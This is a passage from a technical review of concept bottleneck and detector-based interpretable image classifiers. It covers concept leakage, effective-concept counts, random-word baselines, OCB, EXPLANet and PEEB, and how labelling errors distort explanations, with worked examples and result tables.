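where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The score $\hat{C}_i$ reveals more about the class $Y$ than the true label $C_i$ does. In the example, knowing that a photograph contains a lamp is weak evidence for a bedroom, but a "lamp" score above zero proves it. If the true labels are available, one can measure leakage by training one simple classifier on them and another on the scores, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) does. Any advantage of the second classifier counts as leakage.

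Leakage can occur even when the labels are correct. A score can take any value, so the difference between 0.58 and 0.62 can carry information that a yes or no would lose. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that such scores help predict the class even when the concepts are unrelated to it, and that the effect grows with the number of random concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues proved why this happens for linear layers. The earlier network had two features, with weights of 4 and 3 for "bedroom". It gave a photograph with features (2, 1) a score of 11. Suppose we add two meaningless concepts, "pizza", which is the sum of the features, and "violin", which is the first feature minus the second. For this photograph, "pizza" is 3 and "violin" is 1. An answer layer that gives "pizza" a weight of 3.5 and "violin" a weight of 0.5 also produces a score of 10.5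 + 0.5 = 11, and it matches the original score for every other photograph too. The explanation would then give "pizza" as the main reason for the answer "bedroom", because it contributes 10.5 of the 11 points.

The theorem covers a network with $d$ features and a concept layer with $k$ concepts, whose weights are random numbers that nobody has trained. Let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier on the features. With the best possible answer layer, the average squared difference between the two classifiers' scores satisfies

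$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary most.

Each random concept is a direction in the feature space, and the answer layer can form any weight vector that is a linear combination of the $k$ directions. On average, these combinations can capture a fraction $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. For a ResNet18's 512 features, 128 random concepts therefore lower the bound by a quarter and 256 by half. With 512, the directions span the whole space, so they capture all of $w$. LF-CBM had 2,202 concepts for Places365 and 4,505 for ImageNet, both more than the 2,048 features of the ResNet50 it used. With no limit on the weights, its answer layer could have matched a classifier on the original features, whatever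 the concepts were called.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call the same weakness a "linearity problem". Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the concepts between them are mathematically redundant. Bottleneck models whose concepts were random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, still scored more than 85% on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step inside the concept layer so that it and the answer layer no longer reduce to a single layer. This doesn't help if the training labels already encode the class, because a nonlinear layer can learn those labels too.

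### Counting the concepts behind each answer

The theorem implies that high accuracy isn't evidence of meaningful concepts if the answer layer can use hundreds of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models only at the same Number of Effective Concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[(W_F)_{ij} \neq 0\big]$$

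Here $C$ is the number of classes and $W_F$ holds the answer layer's weights. If bedroom uses four concepts, kitchen seven and street four, the NEC is 5. By the theorem's formula, five random concepts lower the bound for a 512-feature network by only 1%, so a low NEC should hurt random concepts much more than meaningful ones. (The answer layer can choose the best five out of hundreds, so random concepts do better in practice than this suggests.)

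To reach a given NEC, Srivastava and colleagues start with a penalty so strong that almost every weight is zero. They relax the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, then delete the smallest weights until it matches exactly. They recommend an NEC of 5 because a user can easily check five concepts.

A low NEC also makes a short explanation more complete. Many methods show only the five largest contributions, although hundreds of smaller ones may also affect the answer. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights per class on CUB, 49% of LF-CBM's answers changed. For two other bottleneck models based on CLIP, LaBo and LM4CV, the figures were 81% and 98%. For VLG-CBM, trained with an NEC of 5, only 0.12% of answers changed.

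### Results on five datasets

The five datasets were CUB, Places365, ImageNet, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100. The two CIFAR datasets contain small pictures of 10 and 100 kinds of things, respectively. The table gives the accuracy at an NEC of 5 for every dataset except Places365.

| Dataset and network | Random concept layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
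| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Srivastava and colleagues report gains of 4.27 to 51.09 percentage points over earlier methods. The smallest gain is over LF-CBM on Places365, where VLG-CBM got about 42%. The 51.09-point gain is over LM4CV on CIFAR-100. It isn't very informative, because LM4CV got 14.6% there and the random layer got twice that. The gaps to LM4CV on ImageNet and CUB are even larger. LM4CV connects every class to every concept, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts for the whole dataset.

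For CUB, the comparison with the random layer is more worrying. The ResNet18 had already been trained to classify the 200 species, and a classifier using five random mixtures of its features per species reached 68.9% accuracy, 15 points better than LF-CBM and only 7 points worse than VLG-CBM. An NEC of 5 evidently reduces leakage much less when the underlying network has already been trained on the classes.

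VLG-CBM also rarely uses absent concepts to explain an answer. On CUB, absent concepts made up 0.56% of its five largest contributions, compared with 23.1% for LF-CBM. Srivastava and colleagues consider explanations such as "not a red crest" less informative. But labels tied to the class would produce the same result, because a model with a few concepts specific to each species has little need to rule out other species.

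In the human evaluation, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the five largest contributions from VLG-CBM and from one other model, and rated which explanation was more reasonable on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the other model) to 5 (strongly prefer VLG-CBM). The average was 3.33 against LF-CBM and 3.38 against LM4CV. With 600 ratings for each comparison, the preference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The ratings also can't show whether the explanations are faithful, since the workers could judge only whether a phrase suited the picture. A language model wrote the phrases to describe the right species, so they should suit most pictures that the classifier gets right.

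### The same classifier with random words

The random layer in these experiments has untrained weights, so it can't benefit from labels that encode the class. De Santis and colleagues ran a stricter test on CUB. They replaced every concept with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza", kept the number of phrases assigned to each species, and left the rest of VLG-CBM unchanged. With only one or two concepts per prediction, the classifier still came close to the original network's accuracy. NEC can't detect this kind of leakage, because the classifier needs only one concept when that concept stands for a whole class. Step 4 didn't prevent it either, since Grounding DINO evidently drew enough boxes for the nonsense phrases.

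They then had the detector search every photograph for every concept. Accuracy dropped substantially with both real and random concepts, and when there were few concepts per prediction, the real ones did only slightly better than the random ones. This is strong evidence that much of VLG-CBM's accuracy at a low NEC on CUB came from giving the detector the species.

The concept layer also learned the new labels poorly. On test photographs, it ranked a photograph the detector had labelled with a concept above one it had not only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Grounding DINO's labels for fine details of birds may be too erratic to learn, or the network's features may not contain those details.

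De Santis and colleagues' own method, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the network rather than from a language model's description of each class. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks features down into a few active components at a time, finds candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 names each one from example images, then labels whether it appears in about 1,000 photographs spread evenly over the classes. This costs about $0.16 per concept. The labels are far from perfect. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 agreed with CUB's human labels 69% of the time when given 25 photographs at once, and 74% when given one.

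They compare models by the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), a variant of NEC. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts, even if bedrooms come in many varieties that need different ones. NCC instead counts how many concepts it takes, on average, to cover 95% of the total contributions to a class's score for a photograph, ignoring their signs. At an NCC of 5, the accuracies were:

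| | CUB | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, searching every photograph for every concept | 69.1% | 64.6% | not feasible |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

On CUB, M-CBM beat its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two performed similarly from an NCC of about 10. So a low NCC reduces leakage for M-CBM, though its random-word version still did far better than chance.

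### What later models report

Later models also use NEC, but often at different levels. At an NEC of 5, M-CBM gets 72.5% on CUB and 71.2% on ImageNet, below the published figures for VLG-CBM (75.8% and 73.2%). Given the random-word test, VLG-CBM's higher figures don't show that its concepts are better. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) makes its comparisons at an NEC of about 30, where leakage is a bigger concern. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 65.7% with 20 concepts on SUN397, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, and a comparable model needs about 70 to match it.

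*Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports the accuracy with random concepts alongside each result. On CIFAR-10, an earlier bottleneck model with about 57 effective concepts got 91.2%, compared with 89.2% with random concepts, so the names contributed at most two points. The paper's own model, which arranges its concepts in a hierarchy, got 91.6% with about seven effective concepts and 76.5% with random concepts in the same hierarchy.

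## Classifiers that decide from detected objects and parts

Unlike VLG-CBM, some classifiers run a detector on every new image and compute the answer from what it finds. The explanation therefore shows how the classifier reached its decision, without relying on a surrogate that might disagree with it. If the last step is a weighted sum, a user can see how much each detection contributed and can correct a mistake by deleting a false box.

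The detector's output can be wrong, because it can miss objects or report ones that are not in the image. The final classifier may also receive more than object names such as "bed, pillow, lamp". Many systems give it an embedding of the image crop around each object, or the crop's similarity to a long list of words. These numbers can also reflect the colour, the lighting and anything else in the crop.

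Detecting objects in every new image is also slow if the list of object names is long. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that SAM 3 needs a separate query for each name. Checking a photograph for 150 objects therefore takes 150 queries.

### Scoring the whole image and its crops

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, introduced a method called OCB that uses a detector only to find out where the objects are. SPLiCE, the method that rewrites a CLIP embedding as a sum of a few word directions, then describes them. OCB works in six steps:

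1. A proposal model draws boxes. This is either Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO's 80 categories, or SAM, which doesn't name what it finds.
2. OCB drops boxes that are too small, too large or too uncertain. With Mask R-CNN, a box must cover between 1% and 85% of the image and have a confidence of at least 0.2.
3. If two boxes have an IoU above 0.5, OCB drops the less confident one. It then keeps the $k$ most confident boxes.
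4. SPLiCE scores every word in a large general vocabulary, once for the whole image and once for each crop.
5. If there are fewer than $k$ boxes, OCB fills the empty places with zeros, so that every image has $k + 1$ lists of scores.
6. OCB combines the lists, and a linear layer computes the answer. Only this layer needs training.

In the bedroom photograph from the start, all five boxes pass the filters, including the doubtful television. With $k = 3$, OCB keeps the bed and the two pillows and drops the lamp, simply because the detector was less sure of it. Suppose the word "pillow" then scores 0.1 for the whole image, 0.2 for the bed's crop, which contains both pillows, and 0.5 and 0.4 for the pillows' own crops. The five ways of combining the lists give:

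| Method | Value for "pillow" |
|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Maximum | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.2 |
| Count of nonzero scores | 4 |
| Sum and count | 1.2 and 4 |

The count is four although there are two pillows, because it includes the whole image and the bed's crop. Concatenation keeps every score separate, but the linear layer then needs four weights for "pillow" instead of one. Steinmann and colleagues warn that the other methods can hide which object a concept came from. With the sum, anyone who saves the individual scores can still find what each crop contributed by multiplying its score by the weight for "pillow".

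The whole image is harder to deal with because its scores go into the same layer as the crops' scores. Part of the classifier's answer may therefore come from the background rather than from any detected object.

### Accuracy and the number of boxes

The researchers built COCOLogic to test OCB on questions about objects. It sorts COCO images into ten classes using logical rules over COCO's human labels. "Empty Seat", for example, means a couch or chair and no person, while "Occupied Interior" means a couch or chair and at least one person. Every image satisfies exactly one rule. The classes are very uneven in size, with 8,252 images in "Occupied Interior" but only 24 in "Animal Meets Traffic".

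The table compares OCB with a bottleneck model that applies SPLiCE only to the whole image. The "more concepts" version of that model has about as many nonzero scores per image as OCB, to check whether OCB does better just because it uses more words. The figures are mean average precision for Pascal VOC and COCO, where an image can have several labels, and accuracy for the other two datasets.

| Model | Pascal VOC | COCO | SUN397 (scenes) | COCOLogic |
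|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 82.4 | 59.2 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Whole image, more concepts | 82.9 | 61.7 | 74.9 | 60.0 |
| OCB with SAM | 84.4 | 63.3 | 75.1 | 62.4 |
| OCB with Mask R-CNN | 85.8 | 64.1 | 75.3 | 68.8 |

Crops clearly help on COCOLogic but hardly help on scenes. But Mask R-CNN has a big advantage on COCOLogic because it was trained to detect exactly the categories that the rules use. With SAM, which wasn't trained on those categories, the gain over the "more concepts" model is only 2.4 points.

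Using more boxes doesn't always improve results. On COCO, using the maximum, the score rose from 60.9 with one box to 64.1 with ten. On COCOLogic, using the sum, accuracy was 67.8% with one box, 68.8% with three and 65.4% with ten. Steinmann and colleagues attribute the decline to faulty or redundant boxes, which are most harmful when a rule depends on a count or an absence. For example, if the detector mistakes a framed portrait above an empty couch for a person, the crop will probably score highly for "man" or "face", and the answer may change from "Empty Seat" to "Occupied Interior". However, the user can look at the box and see that it contains a painting. CLIP also often describes small crops badly, even when the box is right.

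### Whether the classifier has learned the rule

*COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) points out that COCOLogic has shortcuts. For example, a bowl alone predicts one class, although the rule for that class also requires an animal. The new version lets an image satisfy several of its ten rules and marks near-boundary images, which narrowly fail a rule. For "Empty Seat", such an image could show a couch with someone on it.

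| Source of the object labels | Last step | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on near-boundary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | linear | 94.0% | 44.1% |
| People | small network | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | linear | 88.8% | 42.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | small network | 92.1% | 48.5% |
| OCB | linear | 85.8% | 31.2% |
| OCB | small network | 86.2% | 31.3% |
| None (ordinary ResNet50) | – | 86.8% | 40.5% |

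Even with perfect labels, the linear layer wrongly accepts more than half of the near-boundary images. One of the rules is "either a dog or a car, but not both". In a linear layer, a car adds the same amount to the score whether or not there is a dog, so no set of weights can accept images with only one of them and reject images with both or neither. A small network can learn such rules, but its output is not a sum with a fixed weight for each object.

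The small network's results also show how detection errors affect accuracy. Replacing human labels with Mask R-CNN's lowers balanced accuracy by only 7.5 points but near-boundary accuracy by almost 46. Missing a person has little effect on how most images are classified, but it is decisive when the person is on a couch. OCB does worse than using Mask R-CNN's labels directly, so for objects that a detector already recognizes, it seems better to keep its labels than to have CLIP describe the crops.

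### Architectural style from arches and pediments

EXPLANet keeps the names of the parts it detects. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2022) describe it in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations with expert knowledge graphs*. They tested it on MonuMAI, a collection of 1,092 photographs of historical façades in four styles: Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance and Baroque. In these photographs, art experts marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds, such as horseshoe arches and broken pediments.

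A detector trained on these elements finds them in a new photograph. EXPLANet adds up the confidences for each kind of element, so two rounded arches with confidences of 0.7 and 0.65 give 1.35. The sum is a little ambiguous, since one certain arch and three doubtful ones can give the same total. A small network then computes the style from the 14 totals alone, which leaves much less room for hidden information than in OCB.

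The experts' knowledge takes the form of a knowledge graph, here just a list of which elements are typical of which style. Trefoil arches are typical of Gothic, for example, and rounded arches of both Renaissance and Baroque. To explain an answer, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues use SHAP, which estimates the Shapley value of each of the 14 totals for each style. These are the values for one façade:

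| Element | Total confidence | Effect on Renaissance | Effect on Baroque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded arch | 1.35 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Trefoil arch | 0.20 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Broken pediment | 0 | +0.14 | −0.16 |
| Horseshoe arch | 0 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| The other ten | 0 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Sum | | +0.38 | 0.00 |

The sums are differences from the network's average output. If that average matches each style's share of the dataset (23% Renaissance, 32% Baroque), the network's output for the façade is about 0.61 for Renaissance and 0.32 for Baroque.

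Suppose there is a broken pediment above the door and the detector missed it. The total for broken pediments is 0, which the network treats as evidence for Renaissance and against Baroque. Without those two effects, the styles would be about level, at 0.47 and 0.48. A detected broken pediment would count in favour of Baroque, so the miss probably changed the answer. The explanation "Renaissance, mainly because there is no broken pediment" describes the computation correctly but is wrong about the building. The detector drew no box for the pediment that could make the user suspicious.

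Suppose also that the detector mistook a shadow for the trefoil arch. This false detection raises the Renaissance score by 0.04 and leaves the Gothic score unchanged. The classifier would almost certainly give the same answer without it, so a false detection can appear in the record with little effect on the answer.

### Training the detector against the experts' graph

In this example, a trefoil arch counts in favour of Renaissance, which contradicts the graph. SHAP-Backprop uses such contradictions in training. Let $K$ be 1 if an element is typical of the photograph's true style and −1 if it isn't, and let $S$ be its Shapley value for that style. For each detected element, the misattribution is

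$$\beta = \max(0, -K \cdot S)$$

If the façade really is Renaissance, the trefoil arch has $K = -1$ and $S = 0.04$, so $\beta$ is 0.04. The linear version multiplies the detector's ordinary training loss for the arch's box by $1 + \beta$, here 1.04, and the exponential version multiplies it by $e^\beta$. Either version can weight each box separately or apply the largest multiplier in a photograph to all its boxes.

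This makes sense if the arch is a false detection. But if the arch is real and the network gives it the wrong weight, SHAP-Backprop still trains the detector harder, even though the detector was right. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the classifier instead, but didn't try it.

In the results, "mismatches" is the number of links between elements and styles that SHAP finds but the graph doesn't contain. The two SHAP-Backprop rows use one multiplier per photograph.

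| Model | Detection (mean average precision) | Style accuracy | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLANet with Faster R-CNN | 42.5 | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| The same, linear SHAP-Backprop | 41.9 | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| The same, exponential SHAP-Backprop | 44.2 | 88.6% | 1.09 |
| EXPLANet with RetinaNet | 49.5 | 90.4% | 0.86 |
| Ordinary ResNet-101 | – | 84.9% | – |
| Knowledge graph alone, no trained classifier | – | 54.8% | – |

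The test set has only about 220 photographs, so the difference between 84.9% and 86.8% is just four photographs. With RetinaNet, the better detector, the lead is a more convincing 12 photographs. The graph alone does badly, probably because the three elements shared by Renaissance and Baroque make up 43% of all marked elements. Linear SHAP-Backprop greatly reduces the mismatches, but these measure agreement with art historians, not faithfulness to the network. If a network uses trefoil arches in a way that no historian would, an explanation that reports this is still correct.

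Deciding from named parts works less well when different classes have the same parts. On PASCAL-Part, which has 20 kinds of object and 44 kinds of part, EXPLANet reached 82.4% with Faster R-CNN, compared with 87.2% for an ordinary ResNet. Cars and buses have identical lists of parts in that dataset, as do sheep and cows. The graph also can't correct every false detection. If the detector wrongly detects a sheep's legs in the background of a photograph of a person, SHAP-Backprop doesn't correct the error, because the graph lists legs as a part of people.

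### Birds described part by part

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PEEB*, classify birds by matching 12 parts, such as the beak, throat and wings, to written descriptions. The open-vocabulary detector OWL-ViT finds the region that best fits each part's name. A small network turns the region's embedding into one that can be compared with text, and the score for a species is the sum of 12 dot products:

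$$\text{score}(\text{species}) = \sum_{p=1}^{12} s_p \cdot t_{p,\text{species}}$$

Here $s_p$ is the embedding of part $p$ in the photograph and $t_{p,\text{species}}$ is the embedding of GPT-4's description of that part. PEEB identified 88.8% of CUB's test birds after training on a large collection of bird photographs and then on CUB.

Users can change the classifier by editing the descriptions. In one test, PEEB classified a photograph of an eastern bluebird, a species not on its list, as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 descriptions to make a new class, then edited those for the throat and wings to match the website All About Birds, which describes the male bluebird as deep blue above and rusty on the throat and breast. The dot product for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and PEEB classified the bird correctly among 201 species, without retraining. This is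 only one photograph, but a larger test confirmed that the descriptions affect PEEB's classifications. When the researchers swapped descriptions between species, the accuracy of a version without the final training on CUB fell from 64.3% to 0.9%. The accuracy of an earlier CLIP-based method, which also includes the species' names in its text, fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%.

The swap shows that PEEB uses the descriptions, but PEEB would also fail after the swap if each description were just a code for a species. There is some evidence that the words have partly become codes. For the 20 species that the researchers checked, an average of 45% of GPT-4's descriptions contained errors. For example, GPT-4 described the blue bunting's blue belly as "soft, creamy white" and used the same phrase for birds with cinnamon and yellow bellies. Pham and colleagues explain that the model then learns a meaning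 for the phrase that differs from the usual one, so correcting all the descriptions didn't improve accuracy. Correcting the descriptions of 17 species, chosen because the model responded properly to their wording, raised accuracy on these species by 10.8 points.

A part's embedding also seems to contain information about more than that part. PEEB still reached 45.4% accuracy with only the most often visible part, and 37.0% with only the least often visible one. OWL-ViT's embedding of a region also reflects the rest of the picture, so the match for "beak" may depend partly on the wings. The boxes missed the part's marked position about as often when PEEB identified the bird correctly (16.1% of cases) as when it didn't (16.5%). For the nape, they missed about two thirds of the time in both groups. Pham and colleagues conclude that most mistakes come from the matching step, but the figures also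 suggest that PEEB doesn't depend much on what is inside the box it shows.

PEEB also can't mark a part as missing. If the bird faces away from the camera, PEEB still picks the region that looks most like a throat and compares it with 200 descriptions of throats. For every hidden part, the explanation therefore shows a box around some other region, with a score, just as it does for visible parts.

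One remedy is to teach the model where each concept appears as well as the concept itself. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes a bottleneck model that is trained this way. When training images have marked regions, the method uses them to guide which part of the image each concept's score is based on.

### Captions instead of boxes

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detector with a model that writes captions. For most datasets, it writes five captions per image, and a filter removes the names of classes and broader groups. A separate language model, trained only on the captions, then predicts the class. The method reached 76.9% on CUB, well below PEEB, and 73.9% on ImageNet.

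Cagliyan and colleagues call the method leakage-free because the classifier never receives pixels and its training can't change the captions. The classifier therefore can't use information hidden in embeddings, but the wording of the captions can still leak information about the class. If the captioning model recognises a blue jay, it may describe the plumage that blue jays usually have, including parts that the photograph doesn't show.

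The researchers also edited the captions. For the 20 CUB species with the most mistakes, adding the most important phrase for the true species raised accuracy from 41.7% to 55.5%. As with PEEB's descriptions, this shows that the classifier responds to the phrase but doesn't establish that it interprets the phrase as people do.

Captions, like CLIP's text directions, can cover things that have no box, such as dim light, but they don't show where anything is. A caption that doesn't mention a lamp is also weaker evidence that there is no lamp than the result of a detector that looked for one and found nothing.

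## How labelling errors change the explanation

When a detector misses a broken pediment, the explanation for that façade is wrong. A surrogate like ELUDE's gets its weights from thousands of photographs, so a single mistake barely changes them, but many mistakes can change them a lot. The change depends on the number of errors and what they are correlated with.

### Errors that hide part of an object's effect

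Let $X$ be 1 if a photograph contains a bed and 0 if it doesn't, let $W$ be the detector's label, and let $Y$ be the classifier's score for "bedroom". The bed's effect, in the simple sense of a comparison between photographs, is the difference between the average scores with and without a bed:

$$\Delta = E[Y \mid X=1] - E[Y \mid X=0]$$

A researcher who has only the labels will compare photographs labelled "present" with photographs labelled "absent". Suppose the detector's errors are unrelated to the classifier's score, both among photographs with a bed and among photographs without one. Then photographs with a missed bed have the same average score as photographs with a detected bed, and photographs with a falsely reported bed have the same average score as other photographs without a bed.

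Let PPV (positive predictive value, another name for precision) be the share of "present" labels that are right, and NPV (negative predictive value) the share of "absent" labels that are right. Among the photographs labelled "present", a share PPV really contains a bed, so their average score is $E[Y \mid X=0] + \text{PPV} \cdot \Delta$. Among those labelled "absent", a share 1 − NPV contains a bed, so their average is $E[Y \mid X=0] + (1-\text{NPV}) \cdot \Delta$. Subtracting gives the measured effect:

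$$(\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1)\,\Delta$$

Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs contain a bed, and the detector finds the bed in 350 of those 500 and has no false positives. Every "present" label is right, so PPV is 1. Of the 650 "absent" labels, 500 are right, so NPV is 0.77. The factor is then 0.77, so the explanation shows only 77% of the bed's effect. Statisticians call this attenuation, and *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) describes it as easy to show for simple linear regression.

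The factor also depends on how common the object is. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs and 0.5% of ADE20K's. A detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity would have a factor of 0.70 for dogs in Pascal but only 0.08 in ADE20K, where false reports would greatly outnumber real dogs. The same classifier and detector would therefore produce very different explanations for the two collections, even if dogs affected the classifier's output in the same way in both.

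The assumption behind the formula is often false. A bed that is half hidden or badly lit is hard for the detector to find and probably also hard for the classifier to recognise. Shared errors like these make the explanation look better than it would with perfect labels. In the extreme case, the classifier gives a score of 1 to exactly the 350 photographs in which the detector found a bed, and 0 to all the others. The measured effect of the bed is then 1, but its real effect is 0.70, because the classifier misses 30% of the beds.

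### How missed beds give weight to a lamp

Suppose some of the photographs also contain a lamp, which the detector always labels correctly. Lamps appear in 80% of the photographs with a bed and 20% of those without. The detector still misses 30% of the beds, whether or not there is a lamp. The classifier relies only on the bed, giving a score of 1 if there is one and 0 otherwise.

| Labels | Photographs | Photographs that really contain a bed |
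|---|---|---|
| Bed, lamp | 280 | 280 |
| Bed, no lamp | 70 | 70 |
| No bed, lamp | 220 | 120 |
| No bed, no lamp | 430 | 30 |

When the detector reports no bed, a lamp in the photograph is good evidence that it missed a bed. Among photographs labelled "no bed", 55% of those with a lamp contain a bed, compared with 7% of those without a lamp. A surrogate can therefore predict the classifier's output better by giving the lamp some weight.

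Ordinary linear regression finds the weights from the variances and covariances. The variance is 0.2275 for the bed labels and 0.25 for the lamp labels, and the covariance between the two is 0.105. Their covariances with the classifier's score are 0.175 and 0.15. The weights are

$$w_{\text{bed}} = \frac{0.25 \times 0.175 - 0.105 \times 0.15}{0.2275 \times 0.25 - 0.105^2} = 0.61$$

$$w_{\text{lamp}} = \frac{0.2275 \times 0.15 - 0.105 \times 0.175}{0.2275 \times 0.25 - 0.105^2} = 0.34$$

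So the explanation gives the lamp more than half as much weight as the bed, although the classifier ignores lamps completely. The same calculation for other levels of recall gives:

| Share of beds found | Weight of bed | Weight of lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.48 | 0.45 |

When recall is below about 47%, the lamp gets the larger weight. Recall that low is plausible, since Grounding DINO's recall on LVIS was 53%. More photographs would only make the estimates of the same wrong weights more precise.

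With many objects, the errors spread each object's real weight over several labels. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) derives the general formula for a related problem, in which a guess at people's race replaces their actual race. In the notation used here, with one row per photograph and one column per object,

$$\tilde{\beta} = (W^\top W)^{-1} W^\top X \beta + \text{noise}$$

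where $\beta$ holds the real weights and $\tilde{\beta}$ the measured ones. The matrix in front of $\beta$ does the spreading. In the example, it turns a bed weight of 1 into 0.61 for the bed and 0.34 for the lamp. If lamps really lowered the score by 0.34, the two amounts would cancel out, and the explanation would wrongly leave the lamp out.

*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) adds that the other variables' weights tend to become more biased as the measurement error grows. In simulations with labels from automatic classifiers, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that the bias also increased with the correlation between the mislabelled variable and another one. Household objects are often strongly correlated, so explanations of scene classifiers are especially prone to this bias.

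### Errors that follow the network's features

Labelling errors affect a concept bottleneck model differently, because its concept layer learns to predict the labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues studied models that keep a trained network fixed and fit a linear concept layer to its features. They worked out when a layer trained on a labeller's imperfect labels is still the best one for the true labels.

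Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the labels for image $x$, $c^*(x)$ the true concepts and $f(x)$ the network's features. Training stops when no small change to the weights would improve the fit to the labels. With the usual losses, this means that the differences between the layer's predictions and the labels, multiplied by any feature, average zero. To find out whether the weights are also the best for the true concepts, take the difference between prediction and truth and split it in two:

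$$\text{prediction} - c^* = (\text{prediction} - \tilde{c}) + (\tilde{c} - c^*)$$

The first part averages zero with every feature, because training has finished. Only the labelling error is left, so the weights are the best for the true concepts if, for every concept $k$ and every feature $j$,

$$E\big[(\tilde{c}_k(x) - c^*_k(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

Correct labels satisfy this condition, but so do wrong labels whose errors are unrelated to the features.

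Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a boat on water and another 100 show water without a boat. One feature is 1 if a photograph shows water and 0 otherwise. A labeller that reports a boat wherever there is water makes 100 errors, all in photographs where the feature is 1, so the average of the error times the feature is 0.1. The layer will learn to output "boat" when it detects water. If the labeller instead placed 100 false boat labels at random among the 900 photographs without a boat, about 11 would be on photographs of water, and the average would be 0.011.

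Strictly speaking, randomly flipped labels don't satisfy the condition either. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so the errors are correlated with any feature that tracks the concept. But this does little harm. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the best possible score falls from 1 to 0.75 for a photograph with a boat and rises from 0 to 0.25 for one without. A cut-off at 0.5 still separates the two.

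### Correct labels for the wrong photographs

A concept layer can also go wrong with correct labels if they come from a different collection of images, as when two collections gave nearly unrelated vectors for "sofa". For this case, Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known upper bound on the error:

$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \le \text{error}_{\text{labelled}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda$$

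The left side is the concept layer's error on the images it will be used for, and the first term on the right is its error on the kind of images it learned from. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single layer can reach on both collections. The researchers assume it is negligible because "striped" means the same in both.

The remaining term, $\hat{d}$, measures how different the collections are. Researchers estimate it by training a simple classifier to tell from the network's features which collection an image comes from. If the classifier's error rate is $\epsilon$, $\hat{d}$ is about $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. A classifier that only guesses gives 0, and one that is wrong 10% of the time gives 1.6. Half of that is 0.8, and the average error between yes-or-no labels can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

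But $\hat{d}$ is useful for comparing collections, and it requires no concept labels for the new images. Its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 for synthetic images and above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, although two collections give only four pairings. The test was also unusual in taking examples with a concept from one collection and examples without it from the other, so the layer could do well in training by recognising the collection instead of the concept. That probably made the losses larger than if both kinds of example had come from the same collection.

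### Coloured shapes on a white background

To measure these effects, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset, because the concepts in each image are known for certain. Its images show objects such as a red striped square on a white background. They first trained a network on images with several objects, then built bottleneck models to sort images of a single object into 36 classes.

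For each model, they compared two ways of turning the concept scores into an answer. One was the model's own answer layer, trained on the scores. The other was an oracle, a fixed rule that is right whenever the concepts are right. For example, it answers "red striped square" if the scores indicate red, striped and square.

| What the concept layer learned from | Concept accuracy | Oracle's accuracy | Model's own accuracy |
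|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
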